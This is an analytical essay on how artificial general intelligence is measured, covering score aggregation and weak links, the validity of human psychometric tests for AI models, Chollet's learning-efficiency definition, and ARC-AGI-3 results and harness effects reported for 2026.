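### Engines and weak links

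The usual argument for strict rules is that a mind is only as good as its worst part. Hendrycks and colleagues compare general intelligence to the horsepower of an engine, whose weakest components limit its power however good the others are. Khoja and Hiscott write that the whole system is "arguably only as strong as its weakest link".

The engine analogy fits poorly with the AGI score, which adds up the components. A car engine without a fuel pump produces no power, so if the analogy were exact, a system with nine perfect components and no memory storage should score zero. Its AGI score is instead 90%, and its coherence measure is about 38%.

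But the analogy isn't exact, because an engine can run for a while without some of its parts. A car with a broken alternator runs until the battery is flat. GPT-5's lack of lasting memory seems more like a broken alternator, since the model can do a great deal within one conversation. A blind lawyer is a clearer counterexample. The lawyer would score zero for visual processing, and therefore zero on a geometric mean, yet nobody would conclude that the lawyer lacks general intelligence.

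*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* cites the correlations between people's scores on different mental tests as evidence that a weak ability holds back the strong ones. The correlations don't show this, because a shared cause would produce them too. Research showing that poor working memory or slow processing can limit reasoning, which the paper also cites, is better evidence, but it supports a weak-link rule only for those abilities.

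Scoring a system by its weakest ability is easier to defend for a single task than for all tasks at once. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight capabilities for each AI system and combines them with a soft minimum, which stays close to the lowest score without ignoring the rest. It finds that planning actions is among the weakest capabilities of the systems it tested and language among the strongest. Suppose 25 of 100 office tasks require remembering something for a week, and the rest need only reading and reasoning. A system with no lasting memory will fail the 25 however well it reads, but its lack of memory won't affect the other 75. The effect of a weak ability therefore depends on how many tasks need it, which neither a plain average of the ability scores nor an overall minimum takes into account.

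### Weak links in the economy

Economists use the same mathematics to study automation. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another, and in the generalized mean it equals 1 ÷ (1 − *p*). When σ is below 1, *p* is negative and the tasks are poor substitutes. The coherence measure's range of *p* from −1 to 1 therefore corresponds to a range from σ = ½ to perfect substitution.

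When tasks are poor substitutes for one another, even unlimited progress on most of them has a limited effect. Take ten tasks that each start at an output of 1, and set *p* at −1. If nine of them grew without limit while the tenth stayed at 1, the combined output could never exceed 10. Jones and Tonetti build an economic model with such weak links, in which the work people still do limits the gains from automating other tasks. In their simulation, automation makes output only 4% higher by 2040 than it would otherwise have been, and 19% higher by 2060. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert a large matrix (a table of numbers) almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

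This argument concerns whole production processes, where companies can give the missing task to a person. A system that can't choose the matrix is still very useful to somebody who can. The weak link matters more for autonomous work, since nobody is there to do what the system can't.

The highest score on a dangerous ability is more informative about risk than the lowest score or the average. Jones points out that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but bring the risks forward, because breaking one link can damage the whole chain. An AI that was superhuman at software engineering could help someone hack a bank or a virology laboratory, even if it had no memory and couldn't see.

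### Tools that fill gaps

A system can also use tools to get round a weakness, but Hendrycks and colleagues count many such workarounds as contortions and switch off external tools in the memory tests. *a bad definition of agi*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions why they exclude these workarounds but allow others. GPT-5 could reason in writing before answering some of the questions, which also uses a strength in language to make up for a weakness in logic. The post also cites the novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which wolf-like animals become as intelligent as a person only when four or five of them link their thoughts. An AI built from separate parts might likewise be general as a whole but fail a test that disconnected them.

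This is a strong objection to switching things off without a clear principle. It is weaker against the AGI score as a whole, since Hendrycks and colleagues would accept an add-on memory module. They still need to explain why that module is part of the system and a file of notes isn't. Tools that the system makes for itself are even harder to classify. According to Forrester, GPT-6 Astra wrote its own software libraries in the middle of ARC-AGI-3 games to help it solve them.

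A system that has tools may not use them well. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) observes that competent adults compensate for their weaknesses. For example, a student who gets a D after putting off studying starts working harder. In the paper's chess endgame example, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had tools and feedback it could use repeatedly, but seemed to lack the metacognition to correct itself. If this is typical, metacognition deserves special treatment in any aggregation rule, because a system that can't tell where it is weak won't use the tool that would help.

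### Reporting only a profile

One alternative is to publish the separate scores without a total. Even *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* acknowledges that no single number can fully capture general intelligence, and *The Geometry of Benchmarks* makes the list of scores primary and the total optional.

A profile is enough to rank some systems. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten components of the AGI score, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. Comparisons between systems of similar strength are rarely this clear. If two systems were equally likely to lead on each of ten independent abilities, one of them would lead on all ten only 1 time in 512. Otherwise, anyone who wants a ranking has to decide which abilities matter more to them.

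Even ten separate scores can leave out important information. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use, because it may answer one question correctly and a very similar one wrongly. It cites an experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. If a profile shows that a model fails at reading charts, users can check that work and trust the rest. They would have to check everything from a model that fails on one question in five with no visible pattern, even though both models might have the same score for reasoning.

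A profile also can't by itself resolve a contract or forecast that depends on whether AGI has arrived. That takes a rule for turning the scores into a yes or no. Whoever writes the contract or forecast can choose a rule that suits their purpose, as long as testers publish the component scores.

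## Whether tests made for people measure the same abilities in machines

Rules for combining scores are useful only if the scores measure what they are supposed to. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt tests that psychologists made for people, to find out whether AI systems "possess the underlying CHC narrow abilities that humans have". The reasoning has four steps:

1. A test measures a certain ability in people.
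2. A machine passes the test.
3. The machine therefore has the ability.
4. The machine can therefore do the other things that the ability lets people do.

A great deal of evidence links people's test scores to their performance outside the test. Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that general ability strongly predicts job performance and educational attainment. An employer who learns that an applicant did well on reasoning tests therefore learns something about how the applicant will do at work. If a machine gets the same result, the employer may learn only that it can solve that kind of puzzle.

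Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, give an example from law. GPT-4 passed the bar exam, and a person who passes it can usually be trusted not to cite cases that don't exist. Yet a US judge sanctioned three lawyers for citing fake cases that AI had generated.

### Measurement invariance

Psychologists faced this problem with different groups of people long before they faced it with machines. If a mathematics test consists of long word problems and some of the pupils are still learning the language, two pupils who are equally good at mathematics may get different scores because one reads more slowly.

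A test has measurement invariance if people with the same ability have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they belong to. For a score *X*, an ability ξ and a group *g*, this means

P(*X* ≤ *x* | ξ, *g*) = P(*X* ≤ *x* | ξ) for every *x*.

Nobody can observe ξ directly, so researchers usually fit a model to the answers. A simple one for question *i* is

*X<sub>i</sub>* = α<sub>*i*</sub> + λ<sub>*i*</sub>ξ + ε<sub>*i*</sub>.

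Here α<sub>*i*</sub> reflects how easy the question is, λ<sub>*i*</sub> (the loading) is how strongly the answer depends on the ability, and ε<sub>*i*</sub> covers everything else that affects the answer. Researchers estimate α and λ separately for each group. If the estimates differ between groups, test-takers from different groups with the same score may differ in ability.

Sühr and colleagues tested whether a personality test measures the same traits in GPT-4 as in people. Like abilities, these traits can't be observed directly. In a sample of 470 people, the item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, which therefore accounted for 0.6² = 36% of the variation in answers. When GPT-4 took the test 100 times, the loading was 0.25, or about 6% of the variation. But this compares differences between people with differences between runs of one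 model, and the differences between runs may be little more than chance. GPT-4 answered 18 of the 60 items the same way every time. Other experiments created more variation by giving the model different personas, but there was no sign of invariance in those either.

The same check on the AGI score would need results from many AI systems, and Hendrycks and colleagues have scored only two.

### Three ways for invariance to fail

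A machine may have trained on the test, or on something very like it. A benchmark is contaminated if its questions were in a model's training data. Suppose a model can solve half the questions on a 100-question test by reasoning, but 40 of the questions leaked and it remembers the answers. It will get those 40 right and about half of the other 60, so it will score about 70, the same as a person who can solve 70% of the questions.

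Keeping test questions private prevents developers from training a model on them, but they can still train it on thousands of similar ones. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) cites an experiment by Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell on letter puzzles. In a typical puzzle, "abc" becomes "abd", and the test-taker has to work out what "ijk" becomes. The GPT models of the time did much worse when the alphabet was reordered, while people still did well. The models' success with the ordinary alphabet was therefore weaker evidence of reasoning by analogy than the same success would be in a person.

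Chollet points out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that programmers can do something similar without any training data. They can work out how to solve a type of question themselves and write the solution into a program, much as Evans did in the 1960s with ANALOGY.

Training can also make comparisons between models misleading. Sühr and colleagues note that MMLU, the multiple-choice test in one of the Metaculus questions, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A model that improves by ten percentage points in law gains about 176 correct answers, which more than makes up for losing half the chemistry questions. Training every model on the same practice questions before the test makes the models easier to compare with each other, but not with people, who haven't had the same practice.

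A test can also measure different abilities in people and machines because they reach the same answer in different ways. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted a test of working memory in which the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and tries not to reopen boxes that must be empty. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see their earlier moves. The language models could always see their earlier moves, so they could get full marks by rereading them instead of remembering them, as people working from memory had to.

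Several models scored near zero on the harder picture version, even though all their moves were in the input. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the testers added a text description that contained no new information. A low score on this test suggests that a person has forgotten something, but that a model has trouble using information already in its input.

How testers adapt a test can matter as much as which test they choose. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for adapting to changed rules. Their official task for this ability is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. Haznitrama and colleagues tested GPT-5 and nine other models on versions of the same test and on two other tests. They found that the models did best on card sorting, where more of them reached the human range than on the other two.

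The third problem is that some tasks are trivial for people and hard for machines. On the easy picture version of the box test, people scored about 0.96 from memory, while Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 and varied widely over three identical runs. On Raven's matrices, people did better with pictures, while models generally did better with text. People solved about 81% of the picture puzzles but only 43% to 44% of the text puzzles, of which GPT-5 solved 54% to 61%. The human figures are rough, since only nine people tried each text version and the picture results came from an earlier study. But if the reversal is real, the test violates invariance, which requires the two kinds of puzzle to have the same relative difficulty in both groups.

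Haznitrama and colleagues also compared which parts of the tests were hard for people and for models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched people about as closely as people matched one another, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.79 against a human median of 0.79. The other eight models showed almost no match or did relatively better where people struggled. Tests made for people may therefore suit stronger models better, though the evidence is limited to two such models and 11 people.

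### Differences between people and parts of a mind

Even if a test worked equally well for people and machines, the factors in the CHC list of abilities would cover only the ways people differ, which are not necessarily the parts a mind needs. If 1,000 people had exactly the same abilities, factor analysis would find no real factors, even though all 1,000 could see, remember and reason.

Psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether a factor describes anything inside one person. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, discusses the view that differences in a factor can cause differences between people's scores, even though the factor causes nothing within any individual. Weinberger objects that a factor can be a cause only if it acts within individuals. Godman and Bellander, in *Latent Variables, Psychological Constructs, and The Prospect of Scientific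 Kinds in Psychology*, see good reason to accept factors as useful for classification and prediction, but think that research based mostly on comparisons between people conflicts with the common view that psychological properties belong to individuals.

The correlations used to infer the *g* factor reveal little about the mental processes that produce the scores. In the earlier example of four tests, scores correlated at 0.72 within the verbal pair and within the spatial pair, and at 0.36 between the pairs. A general ability and two broad ones can explain these correlations, but so can 88 small processes with no general ability.

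| Tests that use a process | Number of processes |
|---|---|
| Both verbal tests and no others | 20 |
| Both spatial tests and no others | 20 |
| Three of the four tests | 8 for each set of three |
| One verbal and one spatial test | 2 for each pair |
| One test only | 2 for each test |

Each test uses 50 processes. If the processes vary independently and equally from person to person, and a score is their sum, then the correlation between two tests is the number of processes they share divided by 50. The two verbal tests share 20 + 8 + 8 = 36 processes, which gives a correlation of 0.72. A verbal and a spatial test share 2 + 8 + 8 = 18, which gives 0.36. These are the same correlations as in the original example, but here no process affects all four tests.

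Godfrey Thomson proposed an explanation of this kind in 1916. The psychologists Kristóf Kovacs and Andrew Conway developed a similar modern theory, process overlap theory, in which tests correlate because they draw on overlapping mental processes. In such theories, Krakauer explains, *g* summarizes test scores but is not a single capacity that causes them.

A good statistical fit isn't enough to show that a test measures the same ability in machines as in people, because a model can fit well even when the test measures no ability. If 1,000 people each toss ten coins and heads counts as success, the item response model that Burnell and colleagues suggest fits perfectly, with everyone's ability equal to every coin's difficulty, even though the results are due to chance.

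CHC theory is also controversial within psychology. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 2019 critique by Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom, who think the general factor explains most of the differences in people's test scores and the broad abilities add fairly little. Other objections from the same debate are that the theory explains little, makes few testable predictions and is too closely tied to one set of tests. The AGI score relies on the broad abilities because it measures them as separate components. If they are hard to tell apart even in people, the division into ten equal parts has less support from psychology than it seems to.

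### Factor analyses of AI models

Researchers can look for factors in machines directly by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. Ryan Burnell, who later led the work on DeepMind's ten faculties, did this in 2023 with Conway and two others. According to Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, they analysed the results of 29 models on HELM, a collection of language tasks, and found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Their factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards of social science, which they attributed to the small sample.

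In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac tested CHC groupings on 591 models, after removing near-duplicates from an initial 3,862. They assigned benchmarks in advance to reasoning, mathematics, reading and writing, and specialist knowledge. They found a general factor and a second factor that combined specialist knowledge with reading and writing, but the four groups did not fit the results.

Later analyses have used more models or different tests. *From Benchmarks to Skills*, for example, covers a wide mix of tasks, and *AGC-Bench* covers creativity.

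| Analysis | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and others, 2023 | 29 | HELM | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | 12 benchmarks | A general factor with 66% of the variance, and one narrower factor |
| *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) | 60 | 44 tasks | Several distinct skills |
| Kearns, 2026 | 4,395 | 19 tasks, mostly reasoning | Five factors, the largest with 72% of the variance they share |
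| Haznitrama and colleagues, 2026 | 156 | 10 benchmarks | One factor with 75% of the variance |
| Krakauer, 2026 | 19 with complete results | 5 benchmarks | One main component with 90% of the variance |
| *AGC-Bench* (2026) | 83 | 6 areas of creativity | One factor with 81.5% of the variance |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the methods differ, but most are well above the 40% to 60% that Krakauer gives for *g* in people. A high percentage can come from testing old and new models together, so it doesn't show that models have more general intelligence than people. Suppose half the models in a sample are old and score around 30% in both mathematics and law, while the other half are new and score around 80% in both. If scores in the two subjects vary independently within each group, with a standard deviation of five points, their correlation across the whole sample is still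 625 ÷ 650 = 0.96. Within either group, though, a model's law score wouldn't help predict its mathematics score.

Release dates explain only part of the general factor. When Krakauer removed the steady improvement over time, the main component still accounted for 77% of the variance. Kearns found that model size was closely related to the largest factor, and proposed a method that takes size into account, which produced two factors with similar shares, 41% and 36%. But a version that left out size and still adjusted for the curved relationship between ability and scores gave almost the same split. The dominant factor therefore seems to have broken up because of the adjustment for the curve rather than the allowance for size.

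*AGC-Bench* reports that its creativity factor remains after controlling for each model's score on letter puzzles. This suggests the factor isn't only reasoning by analogy, but model size or better training could still explain it.

The narrower groupings look less human than the general factor does. Ilić and Gignac's CHC groups failed, and Krakauer found that once the main component was removed, competition mathematics grouped with doctoral-level science, and school arithmetic with writing code. The AGI score puts both kinds of mathematics in one component. The remaining correlations were mostly negative, averaging −0.24. When five tests contribute almost equally to the main component, removing it makes the remainders sum to about zero, which alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, though Krakauer takes the negative correlations as a sign of specialisation.

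Krakauer also argues that the general factor is weakening as models specialise. The main component of scores on four benchmarks accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four later ones. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and when Krakauer added the models to one growing sample, the share fell only from 95.5% to 93.3%.

Like analyses of people, these analyses cannot detect an ability that doesn't vary within the sample. If every model in a sample scored zero for long-term memory storage, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did, no memory factor would appear, however much the models needed memory.

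### The case against human tests, and the replies

Sühr and colleagues compare giving human tests to AI with attaching a heart monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean the robot was dead. They think researchers should stop treating an AI's scores on human tests as evidence of human traits until they show that the tests measure the same thing in machines as in people.

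Kearns sets out two requirements. Tests of the same ability should agree with each other (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If a mathematics benchmark correlates as strongly with a history quiz as with another mathematics benchmark, there is little evidence of a separate mathematical ability. Agreement with older AI benchmarks isn't enough to show that a new test measures intelligence, because the older ones may not measure it either. They could all be measuring how much computing power went into training.

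The evidence so far is mixed. Haznitrama and colleagues found that results on picture versions of Raven's matrices correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another set of visual puzzles, and at only 0.09 with an average of general benchmarks. The correlation should be higher with similar puzzles if the matrices measure the same ability in machines, but the 0.87 comes from just six models. Their box and card tests correlated much more weakly (0.43 and 0.24) with benchmarks chosen to require the same abilities, and neither correlation was statistically significant. Kearns estimated models' abilities from 18 tasks and used them to predict results on a nineteenth, repeating this for each task. This method predicted better than an existing one on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the average improvement was not statistically significant.

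Sühr and colleagues want researchers to develop tests specifically for AI, based on how AI systems differ. They admit this is hard. Researchers haven't agreed whether to treat a model as one individual or as a population, and many of the thousands of models on public leaderboards are variants of a few originals. Developers might also replace a generation of models before anyone could calibrate a test on it. Tests made only for AI also couldn't show how a system compares with people, which is the comparison most definitions of AGI rely on.

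Defenders of the AGI score can reply that its abilities are a checklist. CHC theory would then help testers remember to cover hearing and memory as well as mathematics, whether or not its factors are parts of a mind. The score would be like socioeconomic status, which researchers calculate from income, education and similar facts. GPT-5 scored 57% because of the tasks it passed, and the score doesn't explain why it passed them, just as a person's status doesn't explain a pay rise that increased it.

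This reply deals with the objections to factors, but anyone who accepts it can no longer infer from a system's performance on the listed tasks how it will do on others. CHC theory also loses any special authority, since the OECD's nine scales are a checklist too. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to want more than a checklist. They write that current systems have serious deficits in "foundational cognitive machinery", which is a claim about what causes a system's failures.

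Burnell and colleagues say their faculties describe what a system can do, not how it does so. They call their taxonomy a practical framework rather than a definitive account of cognition, and expect that some human processes may be irrelevant to machines and that machines may have processes people lack. The objection that a machine reaches its answers differently therefore doesn't apply to their taxonomy. But people think in similar ways, which is one reason to expect that a person who solves 20 varied problems will solve the next. Without that reason, testers need a wider range of tasks to support the same conclusion about a machine.

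Burnell and colleagues accept part of this limitation, saying that cognitive tests can't replace testing a system on the work it will do. They also hope the tests will help explain failures, which is harder to reconcile with taking no position on how a system produces its results. If "poor at planning" means only that a system fails planning tasks, it can't explain why the system fails them.

Requiring the tasks to be private is a good answer to the charge that models have memorised the questions. But it also means that outside researchers can't examine the questions and have to trust whoever audits them.

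Defenders could keep the stronger inference by testing it. For example, they could check whether systems with high attention scores make fewer mistakes than systems with low scores when reviewing long contracts. If so, the attention score would help predict performance on that work, even if attention works completely differently in machines and people.

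## Skill at tasks, or efficiency in learning new ones?

Even a test that measures the same skill in people and machines can mislead, because they may have acquired the skill differently. People have to learn chess, and someone who can learn chess can usually learn many other things. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that a machine's skill at one task doesn't imply the same ability to learn others. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and considered the skills themselves a product of intelligence. If he is right, a test made up of known tasks measures the wrong thing, however many tasks it includes.

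### How developers can buy skill

Chollet argues that developers can make a machine better at a task without making it better at learning. They can build in knowledge of the task, as IBM did with Deep Blue, or add training data. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game *Dota 2*, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But it could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters out of more than 100. Once the public could play against it, people who weren't champions took only days to find reliable ways to beat it.

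An extreme case is a program that stores a good move for each of a vast number of situations in a game, then looks up the stored situation closest to the one it faces. With enough entries it would play superbly, but adding more wouldn't enable it to play any other game. Maudlin's imaginary look-up table is similar, but his objection is to the machine's inner workings. Chollet's is that such a program can't go on to new tasks, which testers can check.

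A high score on a known task reflects a mixture of built-in knowledge, practice and ability to learn, and the score alone doesn't show the proportions. A developer with enough money can keep raising the score by adding knowledge and practice. Chollet concludes that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to acquire a broad range of skills. In Chollet's view, measuring skill is still fine for someone who only wants a machine that plays chess.

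### The definition

Chollet defines intelligence as the rate at which a learner turns what it knows and experiences into skill at new, valuable tasks. Each task contributes roughly

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

- Skill is how well the system does the task after training.
- Generalization difficulty is how much of the solution the system can't get from what worked in training or from what it contained at the start.
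- Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before training.
- Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Repetition of something it has already absorbed doesn't count.

Suppose two systems start with priors of 0.1 and reach the same skill on the same task, but one needs experience of 0.2 and the other 0.7. If generalization difficulty is the same for both, the faster learner scores about 2.7 times as high (0.8 ÷ 0.3). A system that starts with the complete solution scores zero on that task, because it has nothing left to generalize.

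The total is an average over a chosen range of tasks, weighted by how much each one matters, so Chollet has to choose tasks and weights just as the designers of a battery do. The definition also measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it, as Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence does, so nobody can compute the total exactly. Chollet offers the definition as a guide to designing tests and says others may be valid too. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to it.

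### From coloured grids to games without rules

Chollet's paper came with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. To control for priors, the puzzles require only what developmental psychologists think people know at birth or soon after, such as that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. The small number of examples limits experience, and every puzzle has a different rule.

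According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles. Language models did badly for years, even as they grew larger, until OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 did much better. The foundation released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. The winning contest entry that year scored 24%, and in November 2026 GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

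Some of this progress may come from training on similar puzzles rather than from more efficient learning. A model can generate millions of such puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation believes this has happened, intentionally or not. As evidence, it reports that Gemini 3 used ARC's numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the numbering nor the test.

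ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, uses small games and keeps most of them private. The private games are deliberately different from the public ones. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols, but nobody tells the player this. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can use some combination of five keys, an undo command and clicks on cells. It has to discover what each action does, how the guards behave and what counts as winning. Nothing moves until the player acts, so reflexes don't matter. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write code while playing tu93, the model first wrote a program for navigating the maze. It then added one for combat and another for the patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen.

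The score depends on the number of moves, including those made while exploring. If the human baseline for a level is 10 moves and a system takes 20, it earns (10 ÷ 20)² = 25% of the credit. If it takes 100, it earns 1%. Later levels count for more than early ones.

The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, because it kept only games that at least two of the ten people who tried them completed. The baseline for each level is the median number of moves among people who finished it, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. This score is low partly because the ratio of baseline moves to a player's moves is squared, so a player who needs 40% more moves than the baseline on every level scores only 51%.

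### The results in 2026

ARC Prize now reports scores with two kinds of harness. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, while the "Provider Adapter" uses the memory features that a company built for its own models.

| Model | Month of score | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best at launch | March | 0.5% | None reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | None reported |
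| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The 79% figure comes from *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives 81.2% for the same model in an account of the results the foundation released on 4 December. On either figure, Claude beats GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard harness and loses narrowly on the adapted one.

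ARC Prize's results table has a single column for ARC-AGI-3 and doesn't name the harness used. Claude's 97.7% is so far above its score on the standard harness that it presumably comes from an adapted harness. The same column lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6, an apparent gain of 92 points in two months. The gain on the standard harness was 55 points, which is still very large.

### What the harness changes

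In July, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly at simple games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, keeping only a record of moves and brief notes, and deleted the oldest part of that record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. The model therefore worked out each game again at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

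That put the model about ten points below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester. The official figures that month showed a much larger gap, with the model at 7.8% and humans at 100%.

Astra's results suggest that memory accounts for most of the difference in newer models too. On the standard harness, its score varied from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning switched off. Astra could evidently work out almost all the games, but it often lost track of its progress when it had to rely on its own notes.

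The adapted harness seems fairer for comparing models with people. Human testers remembered what they had been thinking a minute earlier, and they too would probably have done worse with only their notes. The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models under the same conditions, and it also tests whether a model can decide what is worth writing down. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to pass with the standard harness.

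Astra needed to keep its reasoning and summarise old material to reach 99.9%, but those features don't explain why it did so much better than its predecessor. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with them, and on the easier public games. The title of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* therefore draws too strong a conclusion from the gap.

A harness can also contain knowledge of the games, and then Chollet's objection applies directly. The foundation released one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. Researchers built another after studying three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against their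 observations and use it to plan. This is a general method of inquiry, but people chose it for the model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet's rule excludes harnesses made for the benchmark but allows general settings available to every customer.

### What counting moves leaves out

Moves are a good measure of how much experience a player needs with a new game. But they cover only part of the denominator in Chollet's definition, because they don't include a model's training. A model trained on a million similar games would start with far more relevant knowledge than a person, and the score wouldn't account for that knowledge. The foundation tries to exclude systems prepared specially for the test, but it can't inspect all the training behind a commercial model. People also start with decades of experience, including experience with video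 games.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a system can also compute for any length of time between moves without losing credit. Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 per game. The foundation paid human testers about $13 per game, plus a $5 bonus for each game they completed. On the earlier ARC tests, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000.

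*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) adds that needing as few moves as a person doesn't show that a system formed the same ideas or revised them for the same reasons. This matters more for predicting how the system will learn something unlike a game than for Chollet's definition, which is about the rate of learning.

### Why a perfect score doesn't prove AGI

ARC Prize considers a system AGI if it can learn anything people can learn, as efficiently as they do. ARC-AGI-3 tests a small part of that. Its games are short, their rules never change at random, and each has a definite way to win. Learning to manage a team or raise a child has none of these features. Marcus expects Astra to have trouble with open-ended tasks, and says nobody yet knows how robustly it can model unfamiliar situations.

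The tests are also better at showing that a system isn't AGI than at showing that it is. The foundation looks for tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI", as *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) puts it, and builds a new test when AI catches up. A system that fails such a test lacks an ability that people have, but it could pass and still lack others that nobody has thought to test.

This resembles the search for failures in Legg's test of minimal AGI, with no fixed end date. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027 to test whether AI can create genuinely new ideas. If ordinary people find the new tasks easy, an AI's failure will still show a gap between AI and people in general. If the tasks require rare inventiveness, the series will have moved from testing typical human ability towards testing an ability few people have.

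### Learning as one component among ten

Defenders of task batteries can reply that the batteries already test learning. Morris and colleagues include learning new skills among their metacognitive tasks, and Burnell and colleagues list learning as one of ten faculties. Hendrycks and colleagues give one point for adapting to changed rules and ten for long-term memory storage, on which GPT-5 scored zero. Chollet's exception for tasks that consist of acquiring skills seems to allow these tests, provided the tasks cover a broad range.

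But including a learning score in a total doesn't meet the objection if high scores on other components can offset a low one, because developers could have raised those other scores through extensive training. Burnell and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting learning separately. A definition of AGI could also require a minimum learning score, but Morris and colleagues leave open whether it should.

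Even with a compulsory standard, the other nine results are hard to interpret. A person who knows a lot of law must have learned it, but a machine's legal knowledge shows little about how fast it could learn another country's law. Private questions don't fully solve this, since developers who know which abilities the battery tests can still train for them. Chollet wants tasks that neither the system nor its developers have anticipated.

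*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* goes further and treats skill and learning efficiency as different quantities rather than competing estimates of the same one. It considers the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It finds that evidence from 2024 and 2025 would support this claim under a definition based on performance, but not under one based on learning.

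An employer needs both skill and the ability to learn. Someone who learns quickly but knows no accounting can't do the accounts tomorrow. A system that can answer questions about today's tax code will become less useful when the code changes if it can't learn the new rules. A test battery could measure both abilities within each subject. Suppose two systems score 80% on questions about real tax law. Testers then give each system ten pages of an invented country's tax rules and ask questions of the same difficulty. If one scores 75% and the other 30%, the second system's skill depended much more on prior knowledge of real tax law.

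## Leaving out physical and embodied tasks

A system could take the test on invented tax rules without a body, and the same is true of nearly every task in the main AGI frameworks. These frameworks exclude physical tasks in different ways.

Morris and colleagues say that physical ability makes a system more general but isn't required for AGI. However, a system gets no credit for it in the general column of their matrix, which covers only non-physical tasks. Physical skill does count in the narrow column, where they would rate a fully self-driving car as Exceptional or Superhuman.

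Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors". Actuators are the parts that make a machine move. Yet the AGI score includes one point for moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately, and 20 points for visual and auditory processing, which also depend on sensors. Some versions of CHC theory list touch and movement among the broad abilities, so Hendrycks and colleagues could have included them and still followed the theory.

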